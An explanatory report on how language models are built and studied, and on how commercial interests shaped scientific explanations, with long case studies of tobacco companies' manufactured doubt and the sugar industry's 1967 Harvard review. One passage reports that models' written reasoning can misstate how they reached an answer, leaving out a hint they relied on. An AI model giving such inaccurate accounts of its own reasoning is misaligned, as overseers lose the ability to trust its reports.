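# Commercial interests and the popular explanations of how AI models work

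## How language models are made, and how to tell whether interests shaped an explanation

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that companies have built on such models. Most people who use them have never studied how they work and know them through popular explanations, which are brief accounts that circulate outside the field. Examples include the claims that a model is "just autocomplete", that it has "emergent" abilities, that it "reasons", and that more scale will fix its flaws. An explanation is deflationary if it makes a model sound like less than it may appear to be, and inflationary if it makes the model sound like more than anyone has shown it to be.

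Companies that sell AI models, their critics, and advocates who warn about AI's dangers all stand to gain or lose depending on which of these explanations the public believes. Industries in a similar position, most notably tobacco, have distorted scientific accounts to serve their own interests. Whether something similar has happened with AI depends partly on the technical facts, so this section begins with them.

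### From raw text to a chatbot

Developers begin with pretraining, which needs an enormous amount of text. Most companies keep the exact mix private, but the research institute AI2 published Dolma, a dataset of three trillion tokens, along with its first OLMo models. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, reports that 85.3% of Dolma comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. Software splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 entries.

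The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that came next. If the model gave that token probability p, its error is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole body of text. To generate text, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities for the next token.

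Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text and does little else when asked. The journalist Kelsey Piper demonstrated this with GPT-2, an old and small OpenAI model, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). Piper typed "who was the president in 1880", and the model continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned. A stronger base model also treats a question as text to continue, but it can often answer if the user arranges the text so that an answer is the most likely continuation.

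Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with instruction tuning, in which they collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to respond similarly. They may then use human preferences as a reward. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out this method, in which people compare the model's outputs and training pushes it toward the ones they prefer. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed from it only in this later training.

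Much recent post-training uses rewards based on results that a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes rewarding mathematical answers only if they match the known solution, and code only if it passes every test. This technique, called reinforcement learning, can strengthen only what the model already sometimes does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed, so every attempt failed and the reward stayed flat until developers fine-tuned the model on a few hundred well-formed examples.

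Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, come largely from this kind of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one, R1-Zero, directly from a base model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the required format, and supplied no human-written reasoning to imitate. The model still learned to reason step by step, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that, to address this, the company alternated reinforcement learning with further tuning on readable examples for the released version.

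Outsiders can inspect this whole sequence in a few cases. AI2 released the data for each stage of *Olmo 3* (2025), from the base model to a "Think" version. For the leading commercial models, the public has only what the companies choose to disclose.

### What researchers know about the finished model

This procedure adjusts a model's weights without specifying what they end up computing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." They say many behaviours remain unexplained.

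Researchers understand some small pieces of how language models work. The best-known examples come from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study of the company's own model, Claude. Anthropic's researchers located patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, altered them and watched the output change. In one test, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the pattern for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. When the researchers removed that pattern, the line ended in "habit". In another test, Claude had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers swapped the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

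Anthropic sells Claude, and talking about the model's "thoughts" makes the product sound more impressive. The interventions are still much better evidence than this wording, because they could have failed. Anthropic also acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of tens of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the field's methods give partial explanations of processes simpler than the abilities people most want explained.

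Even careful explanations get replaced. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that learned a type of abstract algebra. One team explained the algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Nobody had a commercial reason to get it wrong, and the networks were vastly simpler than a chatbot.

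A model's own written steps are not a reliable explanation of how it reached its answer. Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel paths, one estimating the rough total and one working out the last digit, but when researchers asked for its method, it described the standard procedure of carrying the 1. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models relied on a hint in the prompt and left it out of their written reasoning. But it also reports that the written steps tend to reflect the real process when the model needs them to reach the answer, so their reliability varies from task to task.

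### Why every short explanation leaves something out

Nobody can decide whether to trust a chatbot with a tax return, or how to write a law about one, by inspecting billions of weights, so even specialists need a shorter explanation. *What Broke & Why* sums up training by saying that pretraining gives a model "knowledge", supervised tuning gives it "form" and preference tuning gives it "taste". This summary is helpful, but it omits reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which is the handbook's main subject. The handbook also says that developers of reasoning models often skip preference tuning.

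Barez and colleagues call any translation of a network's computation into terms a person can follow "inherently lossy", and nobody can yet measure how much is lost.

An omission is weak evidence of a motive, but omissions that consistently favor one side are somewhat better evidence. Barolo argues that companies have strong incentives to present their models as partners that understand and reason, and cites OpenAI's launch of GPT-5, advertised as having "built-in thinking". The phrase "just predicts the next word" leans the other way by leaving out post-training, and critics and defenders still dispute how much that omission matters.

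### False, misleading or merely convenient

Three kinds of explanation are easy to confuse once money is involved.

Some explanations are false, such as the idea that a chatbot finds each answer in a stored list of questions and answers. Models do memorise some text, but the Dallas experiment rules this out as a general account, because changing an intermediate concept changed the model's answer, and it would not have changed an entry in a list.

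Others are true but still mislead. In *Highbrow climate misinformation*, the philosopher Joseph Heath gives an example from outside AI. The anti-poverty charity Oxfam accurately reported that about 71 percent of carbon emissions since 1988 can be traced to 100 fossil fuel producers. But it put the figure under a heading about "Big Oil" and wealthy corporations, although the largest of those producers are states and state-owned enterprises, and investor-owned companies account for less than half of those emissions. Heath has met academics and activists who concluded that nationalising fossil fuel companies would speed the move to clean energy. He thinks it would probably do the opposite. Checking only whether the sentence is true would miss the problem, which is what a normal reader goes on to believe.

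An explanation can also be true, give its audience a fair picture, and happen to suit someone. Members of a climate advocacy group once asked Matt Burgess, who researches ways to bridge political divides, how to counter oil and gas misinformation. He asked what the industry was saying. It was running advertisements that called Colorado's natural gas industry one of the cleanest in the world, and Burgess replied that by many measures this was true, regardless of who said it or why. The same explanation can still mislead part of its audience, as these advertisements would have misled a viewer who took them to mean that gas does no harm.

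### How industries have influenced science

*The Science for Profit Model* (2021), by Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore of the Tobacco Control Research Group at the University of Bath, is the fullest general account of commercial influence on science. They analysed 68 books, papers and reports and found eight industries that had repeatedly tried to influence science or its use in policy: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and tobacco. They sorted what these industries did into five broad strategies.

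| Strategy | An example |
| --- | --- |
| A. Skew the research that gets done and published | The alcohol industry funded research on alcohol education programmes, an alternative to regulating the industry. |
| B. Skew how people interpret research | After a study linked beryllium, a metal used in weapons, to lung cancer, industry-funded scientists re-analysed its data with changed parameters, and the increase lost its statistical significance. |
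| C. Spread favourable science and keep the rest from view | The chemicals industry hired a public relations company that trained scientists and organised over 400 media interviews about dioxin, an industrial by-product, in five months. |
| D. Shape the rules by which governments use evidence | In trade talks between the US and the EU, which later stalled, pesticide lobby groups pushed for a method of assessing hormone-disrupting chemicals that relies on a safe level of exposure. Experts thought such a level nearly impossible to determine. |
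| E. Manufacture trust in the industry | ExxonMobil contributed to a $225 million climate and energy project at Stanford University, then advertised its relationship with the "best minds". |

In the model, these strategies increase the volume, credibility, reach and use of science that favours the industry, and reduce them for science that does not. This creates doubt about harms, builds support for the industry's preferred remedies and gives the industry a role in scientific debate. Those effects weaken policy, prevent lawsuits and keep sales up.

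All eight industries used four or five of the strategies, but Legg and colleagues searched for literature about corporate influence, so their review cannot show how often industries leave science alone. Some of the differences between industries probably reflect how many documents are available. Tobacco used all 19 of the typology's narrower tactics and gambling only 10, but courts have forced tobacco companies to release far more documents. The review also left out studies that dealt solely with influence on marketing or product development. Much of what AI companies tell the public about their models is marketing, so the typology covers only part of this report's subject.

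Research that an industry funds because it is "safe", such as a study of alcohol education, can still be methodologically sound. The distortion is in which questions get funded.

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) examines manufactured doubt, the deliberate misrepresentation of well-supported findings to promote an agenda. It lists 28 tactics drawn from five cases (tobacco, coal, sugar, a pesticide maker and a think tank active on climate). All five organisations attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used hyperbolic language and sought influence over government. Goldberg and Vandenberg treat this combination as the strongest sign that doubt is manufactured. That seems too quick, because people in an honest scientific dispute also criticise each other's methods, look for eminent allies and lobby, and some of them exaggerate.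 Of the five tactics, only misrepresenting data separates manufactured doubt from honest dispute, and spotting it requires knowing the data. Goldberg and Vandenberg concede that outsiders cannot always determine intent.

### Six questions to ask of any explanation

So tactics alone are a poor guide. The following questions are about evidence, money and effects, and they apply equally to a cigarette company's explanation of cancer and a software company's explanation of reasoning.

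1. **What did the evidence support when the explanation spread?** The standard is what researchers knew then. An account that later work overturned may have been the best one available.
2. **Who said it first, and with what stake?** A phrase may start with a disinterested academic and only later become useful to a company, or start in a sales department and pass into textbooks.
3. **Who paid to spread it?** Payment includes grants, advertising, conferences and public relations work as well as direct fees.
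4. **What did its promoters know privately?** This is the best test of deceit, and usually the hardest to apply, because the answer tends to sit in internal documents that only a lawsuit or a leak brings out. Where no such documents exist, the answer is "unknown", which is different from "nothing".
5. **Whose decisions did it change?** An explanation that everyone repeats and nobody acts on does little harm. The ones that matter reach patients, buyers, investors, judges or regulators.
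6. **Would it have spread without the money?** Simple, vivid stories travel by themselves. If people with no stake were already repeating an explanation, funding may have added little.

These questions apply to critics too. Campaign groups depend on donations, authors on sales and laboratories on grants, and each can benefit when the public accepts a particular account of the danger or the hype. Researchers who study industry influence have careers that depend on finding it. In Heath's example, a charity and a newspaper presented the data in a misleading way that made the oil companies look worse than the data justified.

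None of these interests shows that a claim is false, but an interest is a reason to check. Goldberg and Vandenberg list the personal attack, which dismisses an argument by discrediting whoever makes it, among the fallacies that industries exploit. Legg and colleagues' review included five studies whose authors had funding from, or other ties to, the industries they were investigating. The reviewers analysed these five separately and found no substantive difference from the rest.

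## Tobacco companies and doubt about lung cancer

Tobacco is the best-documented case of an industry distorting a scientific explanation. Evidence against cigarettes was accumulating before the industry organised a response. Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper associating smoking with lung cancer in 1939 (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, 2024). In 1950 larger studies compared lung cancer patients with other patients. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that 96.5 percent of 605 men with the disease had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, against 73.7 percent of male patients without cancer. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found 2 non-smokers among 649 men with lung cancer and 27 among 649 men without it. The percentages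 look close because nearly every man smoked, but the British figures imply that smokers had about 14 times the odds of lung cancer that non-smokers had.

Studies like these can mislead if patients misremember how much they smoked, or if smokers differ from other people in some other way. In late 1953, Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported an experiment in which they painted tar from cigarette smoke onto the backs of mice, and 44 percent of the mice developed skin cancer. By the end of that year, there was strong reason to think that cigarettes caused lung cancer, but still some room for doubt, since mouse skin differs greatly from a human lung.

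### The Plaza Hotel meeting and the "Frank Statement"

In mid-December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with Hill & Knowlton, the country's most influential public relations firm. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, organised the meeting, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. PBS's *A Council of War* attributes the meeting to fear that two studies linking smoking to lung cancer could destroy the industry.

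John Hill, the head of the firm, had quit smoking for health reasons in the early 1940s. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007) describes how his staff considered and rejected personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety. They also distrusted advertising, because the public knew that advertisers were self-interested, whereas science was seen as disinterested. They therefore set out to gain authority over the science, and began by listing scientists who doubted the link, criticised statistical methods or had other theories of what causes cancer.

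The executives also agreed not to compete over health. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009) cites the public relations firm's planning memorandum, under which no company would suggest that its product was "less risky than others". A company that advertised a safer cigarette would have implied that the others were dangerous.

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers in 258 cities, with an estimated 43 million readers. They questioned the research linking smoking to lung cancer and cited "distinguished authorities" who saw no proof. Some of those authorities had said the cancer hypothesis might have merit and had only asked for more research. The companies also said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to support research into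 every aspect of smoking and health.

In January 1954, calling the link between smoking and lung cancer unproven was still defensible. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer who represented the industry, later said that many of its officials had expected the charge to turn out false. But the companies kept calling the link unproven for more than forty years, and that became much harder to defend as the evidence grew.

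### What the research committee funded

To carry out the promise, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. They chose its scientific advisory board, and the first board had no members known to accept that cigarettes cause lung cancer. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that the committee also hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation.

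In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* (1960), an address to a cancer association in Rochester, New York, the committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, reported that he and the board had given about $3.5 million in grants to independent scientists over six years. In a lawsuit the same year, he testified that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that it caused cancer. He refused to conduct animal experiments, which he considered relevant only to animals, and the committee sponsored no epidemiology (the study of disease in populations). The committee therefore had almost no way to answer the question it had promised to investigate.

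In a 1963 remark quoted by Tobacco Tactics, Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, called most of the industry's research "diffuse" and said it was not designed to test the case against cigarettes. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the council, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health, although the vast majority believed smoking caused serious disease. The grants fit the first strategy in the Science for Profit Model, which is to skew the research that gets done.

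*The state of knowledge regarding tobacco harm, 1920-1964* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2006) compared the committee's once-confidential literature reviews with those of the US Public Health Service. The committee's reviews were unbiased and reasonably comprehensive, and from 1956 its members received summaries of new epidemiological studies an average of 2.3 months after publication. The two bodies saw similar evidence but made very different public statements about it. This is some evidence that the committee was more than a publicity front, but it also weakens any defence that the companies did not know what researchers were finding.

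### Public statements and private ones

Company scientists reached their own conclusions. Claude Teague, a young chemist at RJ Reynolds, surveyed the literature in 1953 and cited 78 papers. Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, began studying smoke from the company's Camel cigarettes soon afterwards. Both later directed research there.

| Years | In public | In private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1953–54 | The companies, in the Frank Statement: "there is no proof" that smoking is a cause of lung cancer. | Teague: clinical data "tend to confirm" the relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. |
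| 1956–57 | George Weissman, Philip Morris: "not one shred of conclusive evidence" supports the link. | Rodgman: the smoke contains several compounds of a family that includes carcinogens, and the company needs a way to remove them. |
| 1958–59 | Lewis Gruber, chairman of Lorillard: "I believe in the innocence of our products". | A British American Tobacco scientist, after visiting experts in the US and Canada: all but one believe that smoking causes lung cancer. |
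| 1962–63 | Reynolds, to a schoolteacher: medical science has been unable to establish a direct causal link with any disease. | Rodgman: the evidence against smoking is "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". |
| 1970–71 | Joseph Cullman, chairman of Philip Morris, on television: "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous". | Philip Morris's director of research: the industry is interested in evidence that it believes denies the charge. |

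Some of these pairs are stronger evidence than others. Weissman worked for Philip Morris and Rodgman for Reynolds, so the second row does not show that Weissman knew of Rodgman's results. Teague described the animal evidence as extensive but inconclusive, so a Reynolds executive who read his survey in 1953 could have sincerely thought the question was open. The fourth row is more damaging because both statements came from Reynolds within about a year. Rodgman also reported in 1962 that much of the research department's data remained unpublished because it concerned cancer-causing or cancer-promoting compounds, or patentable material.

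### The search for another cause

On 1 May 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity body, sent its president a memorandum. In a passage that SourceWatch reproduces from the findings of a later trial, Panzer wrote that the industry had followed a single strategy for nearly twenty years. It consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", defending the right to smoke without urging people to do so, and calling for objective research as the only way to settle the question. Panzer's description was generous, since executives like Cullman did deny the charge.

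Panzer thought that this strategy had worked in the courts and in politics but was failing with the public. He argued that people needed another explanation of lung cancer to believe in, and that the industry was not giving them enough. He suggested two. The "constitutional" hypothesis held that smokers differ from non-smokers in important ways, and that some inborn trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. The "multifactorial" hypothesis held that many things contribute to the illnesses people blame on smoking, and that the list grows as science advances.

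The constitutional hypothesis had a respectable history. The statistician Ronald Fisher defended a version of it in the late 1950s, although he was also a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. It was also testable, and in 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong such a trait would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden trait multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p of smokers and a smaller share q of non-smokers have the trait, then the ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' is

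(1 + p(k − 1)) / (1 + q(k − 1)).

Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For an inborn trait alone to explain this difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, however much it raised the risk of cancer, and nobody had found such a trait. The risk also fell among people who gave up smoking, which is hard to explain by something they were born with.

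The multifactorial hypothesis, by contrast, is true, since asbestos and radon also cause lung cancer. But smoking causes most cases, and a smoker who heard only that scientists suspected more and more factors would have underestimated the danger of cigarettes.

Panzer recommended both hypotheses as "credible alternatives" and outlined a plan to spread them in a believable way, so he was choosing causal explanations by their effect on an audience. Other industry documents indicate that tobacco companies supported research along these lines.

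### How much the campaign changed what people believed

The usual evidence of public doubt comes from polls. In January 1954, 41 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. By September 1999 the figure was 92 percent. In a 1970 study for RJ Reynolds, 68 percent of smokers answered "true" or "don't know" to the statement "Cigarette smoking in moderation is safe".

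These figures show widespread misunderstanding among smokers, and the Reynolds study shows that the company knew about it. They are much weaker evidence that the campaign caused the misunderstanding. The Gallup poll came in the same month as the Frank Statement, so it doesn't measure opinion before the campaign. The Reynolds result combines people who believed a false statement with people who were unsure, and "moderation" means different things to different smokers. Belief that smoking causes lung cancer also more than doubled while the companies were still disputing it, so the campaign did not prevent the public from learning the truth. It may have slowed that learning, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the companies had stayed silent.

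Many other things would have encouraged smokers to doubt the evidence. Nicotine is addictive, most people they knew also smoked, and filters seemed to make smoking safer. The companies heavily promoted the idea that filters helped, and their own documents show that by the early 1970s they knew that smokers of low-tar brands inhale more deeply and puff more often to get the same nicotine.

Opinion polls may also be the wrong measure of the campaign's effect. According to the government's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the industry's position was meant to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". A person can tell Gallup that smoking causes cancer and still use the supposed controversy as a reason to put off quitting. If the campaign worked mainly this way, it could have led to many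 deaths while barely changing the poll results.

The companies have exploited this uncertainty. In litigation they have argued that smokers always knew the risks, although their advertising tried for decades to reassure smokers. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that in a later dispute they argued that the trial judge's findings concerned the accuracy of their statements, not whether they had actually deceived anyone.

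### Who wrote the reviews of passive smoking

The effect of industry money on scientific literature is easier to measure. As evidence grew that cigarette smoke harms non-smokers, tobacco companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund studies that would appear independent. The influential papers it funded on second-hand smoke did not disclose their connection to the industry.

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. They examined 106 reviews, 39 of which concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 percent) reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the 75 reviews by other authors (13 percent).

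After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review status, Barnes and Bero calculated an odds ratio of 88.4 (95 percent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as the others to find no harm, at 94 percent against 13 percent. The odds ratio is much larger because it compares the odds, which were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, and it grows very large when nearly everyone in one group gives the same answer. The interval is wide because so few affiliated authors disagreed, but even its lower end is a very large effect.

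The funding effect may exist because money changed what authors concluded, or because the industry sought out authors who already doubted the harm, as Hill's staff had done in 1953. The study cannot separate these explanations. Either way, anyone who judged scientific opinion by counting reviews would have thought the experts were far more divided than they were.

Peer review is a poor defence against companies using research to create doubt about lung cancer. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025) point out in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* that reviewers cannot tell when a company has deliberately picked datasets that underestimate the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Reviewers also cannot object to technically sound research whose purpose is to draw attention to other causes.

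### How the case was finally proved

Scientists showed that smoking causes cancer without needing the industry's files. The US Surgeon General reached that conclusion in a 1964 report, and Congress passed a law the next year requiring a warning on cigarette packs. Britain relied on voluntary agreements with the companies, and warnings became mandatory there only in 1991. Gilmore and colleagues describe the first agreement, in 1972, under which packs carried "health hints" such as advice to leave a long stub.

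Until the 1990s, outsiders could show that the tobacco companies were wrong and profited from being wrong, but deceit was harder to prove. A company that says "more research is needed" may sincerely believe it, and no one can tell from its advertisements whether it does. Whistleblowers and lawsuits then made the companies' internal papers public, and the first research based on them appeared in 1995.

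The main tobacco companies settled with 46 states in the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998. Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, note that the agreement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The federal government sued in 1999 under a law written to fight organised crime. The trial lasted nine months and produced almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers for more than fifty years, but she found that the government had failed to prove that they deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

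Different people in the table above knew different things, and the appeal depended partly on this problem. The D.C. Circuit doubted that a court could prove a company's intent to deceive by combining what separate employees knew. It upheld the ruling in 2009 because the evidence supported a narrower inference, that senior executives knew of their own companies' research and approved public statements that contradicted it. The judges wrote that they were not dealing with "accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade". The companies made only legal arguments on appeal, and their lawyer told the court that they had not challenged any finding of fact.

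Lawyers selected many of the best-known documents to win cases, so readers cannot tell from them how typical the damning memoranda were. A long trial in which the companies could submit their own evidence partly corrects for this. The files are also incomplete in a way that favours the industry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that in 2004 the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven executives and officers had violated an order to preserve evidence.

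In 2009 Congress also passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products and restricted descriptions such as "light" and "mild". The courts rejected the companies' arguments that the Act or the 1998 settlement had removed any reasonable likelihood of further fraud. Kessler had also ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about the health effects of smoking, and they fought over the wording for years. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, the statements appeared on company websites and cigarette packs in 2018 and in shops in 2023.

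## The sugar industry and the 1967 review that blamed fat

In 2016, researchers published letters showing that a sugar trade group had paid Harvard scientists to write a review of diet and heart disease. Journalists have since compared the sugar industry with tobacco companies, whose executives publicly denied what their own scientists had told them privately. Nobody disputes the payment, but historians disagree about what it changed.

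In the 1950s and 1960s, many Americans were dying of coronary heart disease, in which deposits build up in the arteries that supply the heart, and scientists suspected that diet was a cause. Most leading nutritionists blamed saturated fat, found in butter and meat, because it raises cholesterol in the blood. A smaller group blamed sucrose (table sugar), which some studies had linked to higher levels of cholesterol and triglycerides, another fatty substance in the blood.

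### Project 226

By 1954, the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, had recognised that the sugar industry would benefit if Americans adopted low-fat diets, because the average person would eat over a third more sucrose, according to the University of California, San Francisco press release *Sugar Papers Reveal Industry Role in Shifting National Heart Disease Focus* (2016).

Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* (2016) describes what followed. In 1964 John Hickson, the foundation's director of research, proposed that it "embark on a major program" against "negative attitudes towards sugar", partly by funding research to "refute our detractors". He recruited Fredrick Stare, who chaired the nutrition department at Harvard's school of public health, to the foundation's scientific advisory board. In July 1965, just after a medical journal published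 articles linking sucrose to heart disease, Hickson approached Mark Hegsted, a professor in Stare's department.

The foundation called the commission Project 226 and agreed to pay Hegsted and his colleague Robert McGandy $6,500, about $48,000 in 2016 dollars, to review the papers that found "some special metabolic peril in sucrose". Hegsted asked Hickson for the papers, and Hickson sent at least five that threatened the industry. Hickson wrote that he would be disappointed if sugar got lost in "a cascade of review and general interpretation", and Hegsted promised to cover it "as well as we can". In April 1966 Hegsted explained that the review was late because he had to "rework a section in rebuttal" each time a group in Iowa produced more evidence against sugar. Hickson received drafts, though the letters don't show whether he asked for changes. He told Hegsted that the final version was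 "quite what we had in mind".

McGandy, Hegsted and Stare published the review in two parts in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. They disclosed other industry funding but not the Sugar Research Foundation's. The journal did not ask authors to disclose conflicts of interest until 1984, so they broke no rule. The omission was still misleading, since a reader who saw some funders listed would have assumed the list was complete. The foundation's successor, the Sugar Association, conceded in 2016 that the foundation "should have exercised greater transparency".

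### The charge of a double standard

Cristin Kearns, a dentist who had become a researcher at UCSF, found the letters among Hegsted's papers in a Harvard library. She published an analysis in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in September 2016 with Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz, who had written extensively about the tobacco industry's files. They drew on more than 340 documents, mostly letters between the industry and two scientists.

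McGandy, Hegsted and Stare wrote that there was "no doubt" that the only dietary change needed to prevent heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. The main charge made by Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz is that the reviewers heavily criticised studies that implicated sugar while ignoring the limitations of studies that implicated fat. Glantz told a reporter that the reviewers had thrown out entire classes of epidemiological evidence on sugar.

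The reviewers also treated blood cholesterol as the only significant risk factor. If they had also counted triglycerides, the amount of sugar in the American diet would have looked more dangerous. A reader who accepted their choice of measure might never have noticed that it favoured sugar.

### What the Harvard scientists already believed

A double standard can come from conviction as easily as from money. In *Was there ever really a “sugar conspiracy”?*, published in *Science* in February 2018, the public health historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer argued that Kearns and her colleagues had stretched the comparison with tobacco too far and had judged people of the 1960s by later standards (Johns and Oppenheimer, 2018). Johns (2023) said in *Science AMA Series* that they had no funding for the work beyond their universities' support.

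Their best argument is that Hegsted's group at Harvard reached its conclusion before the sugar industry paid for the review. According to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), a release from Oppenheimer's university, the group had just finished a study showing that saturated fat raised blood cholesterol and that sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for that study and was dismayed by the result. The sugar industry learned of the findings afterwards and paid the same scientists to review the literature and elaborate on their theories.

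The group also held the majority view. The American Heart Association had advised Americans to limit saturated fat in 1961, six years before the review. John Yudkin, the British nutritionist who led the case against sugar, had weak evidence, mostly comparisons between countries, according to *Fat, Sugar, Whole Grains and Heart Disease* (2018). He had reported that heart attack patients tended to be heavy sugar users, but high-profile attempts to replicate this failed, as Johns and Oppenheimer noted in a *Slate* article quoted in *Big butter* (2018). Yudkin also had industry funding, from dairy and egg producers who stood to gain if people blamed sugar.

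Hegsted's later career suggests the sugar industry had not bought him. By his own account, reproduced on Food Politics, he told a Senate committee in 1976 that Americans should eat less sugar as well as less fat, and the committee's Dietary Goals "almost duplicated" his advice. The first edition, in early 1977, recommended cutting sugar to 15 percent of calories (U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, *History of the Dietary Guidelines for Americans*). The second called for cutting refined and processed sugar by about 45 percent, to about 10 percent of energy intake (U.S. Senate, *Dietary Goals of the United States*). Hegsted later lost a government job after his low-fat advice angered the beef industry.

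This is good evidence about Hegsted's independence but weaker evidence about the review. According to The Verge's *Inside the fight over the sugar conspiracy*, the Senate committee based its sugar goal on tooth decay and possibly diabetes. Someone could support that goal and still think sugar had nothing to do with heart disease, which is what the sugar industry had wanted the review to argue.

### Was the review biased, and did the money bias it?

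In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, published in *Science* in May 2018, Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz answered that Hegsted's beliefs and his clashes with other sponsors "have no bearing" on whether the review was biased, because scientists have always had a duty to apply objective criteria. Johns and Oppenheimer replied on the same page that reviews in the 1960s typically mixed published findings with the author's opinion, and that nobody had shown this one would have reached different conclusions without the sugar money.

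Kearns and her colleagues make a reasonable case that the reviewers were harder on the evidence against sugar than on the evidence against fat. Walter Willett, who ran the Harvard nutrition department in 2016, partly disagrees. He told Scientific American that the evidence against fat was "considerably stronger" at the time and that he would accept most of the review's interpretations. Willett knew Hegsted and holds a professorship named after Stare, so he isn't neutral, but the failed attempts to replicate Yudkin's findings support him. Kearns and Willett can both be right, because stronger evidence against fat didn't justify overlooking its flaws.

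It is much less clear whether the money caused the imbalance. The nearest thing to a comparison is the dairy-funded study, in which the same group reached the same view without sugar money. The letters suggest that the foundation's payment explains why the review existed and why it focused on sugar, while the authors' prior beliefs are enough to explain its conclusion. Willett allows that the relationship could also have caused "some subtle bias, even if unconscious", and nothing in the letters rules that out.

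The timing is also less clear for Stare than for Hegsted. Neurath (2025) reports in *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* that Stare had received sugar industry grants since 1944, more than twenty years before the review. Neurath campaigns against water fluoridation and his paper argues for that cause, so his interpretation of motives needs caution. If the dates are right, though, nobody can say with confidence what Stare would have believed without the industry's support.

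### Did it change policy?

In their 2018 letter, Kearns and colleagues denied concluding that the review meaningfully shaped dietary science and policy. They said they had concluded only that the review's sponsorship, along with other evidence, suggested that the industry "may have a long history of influence".

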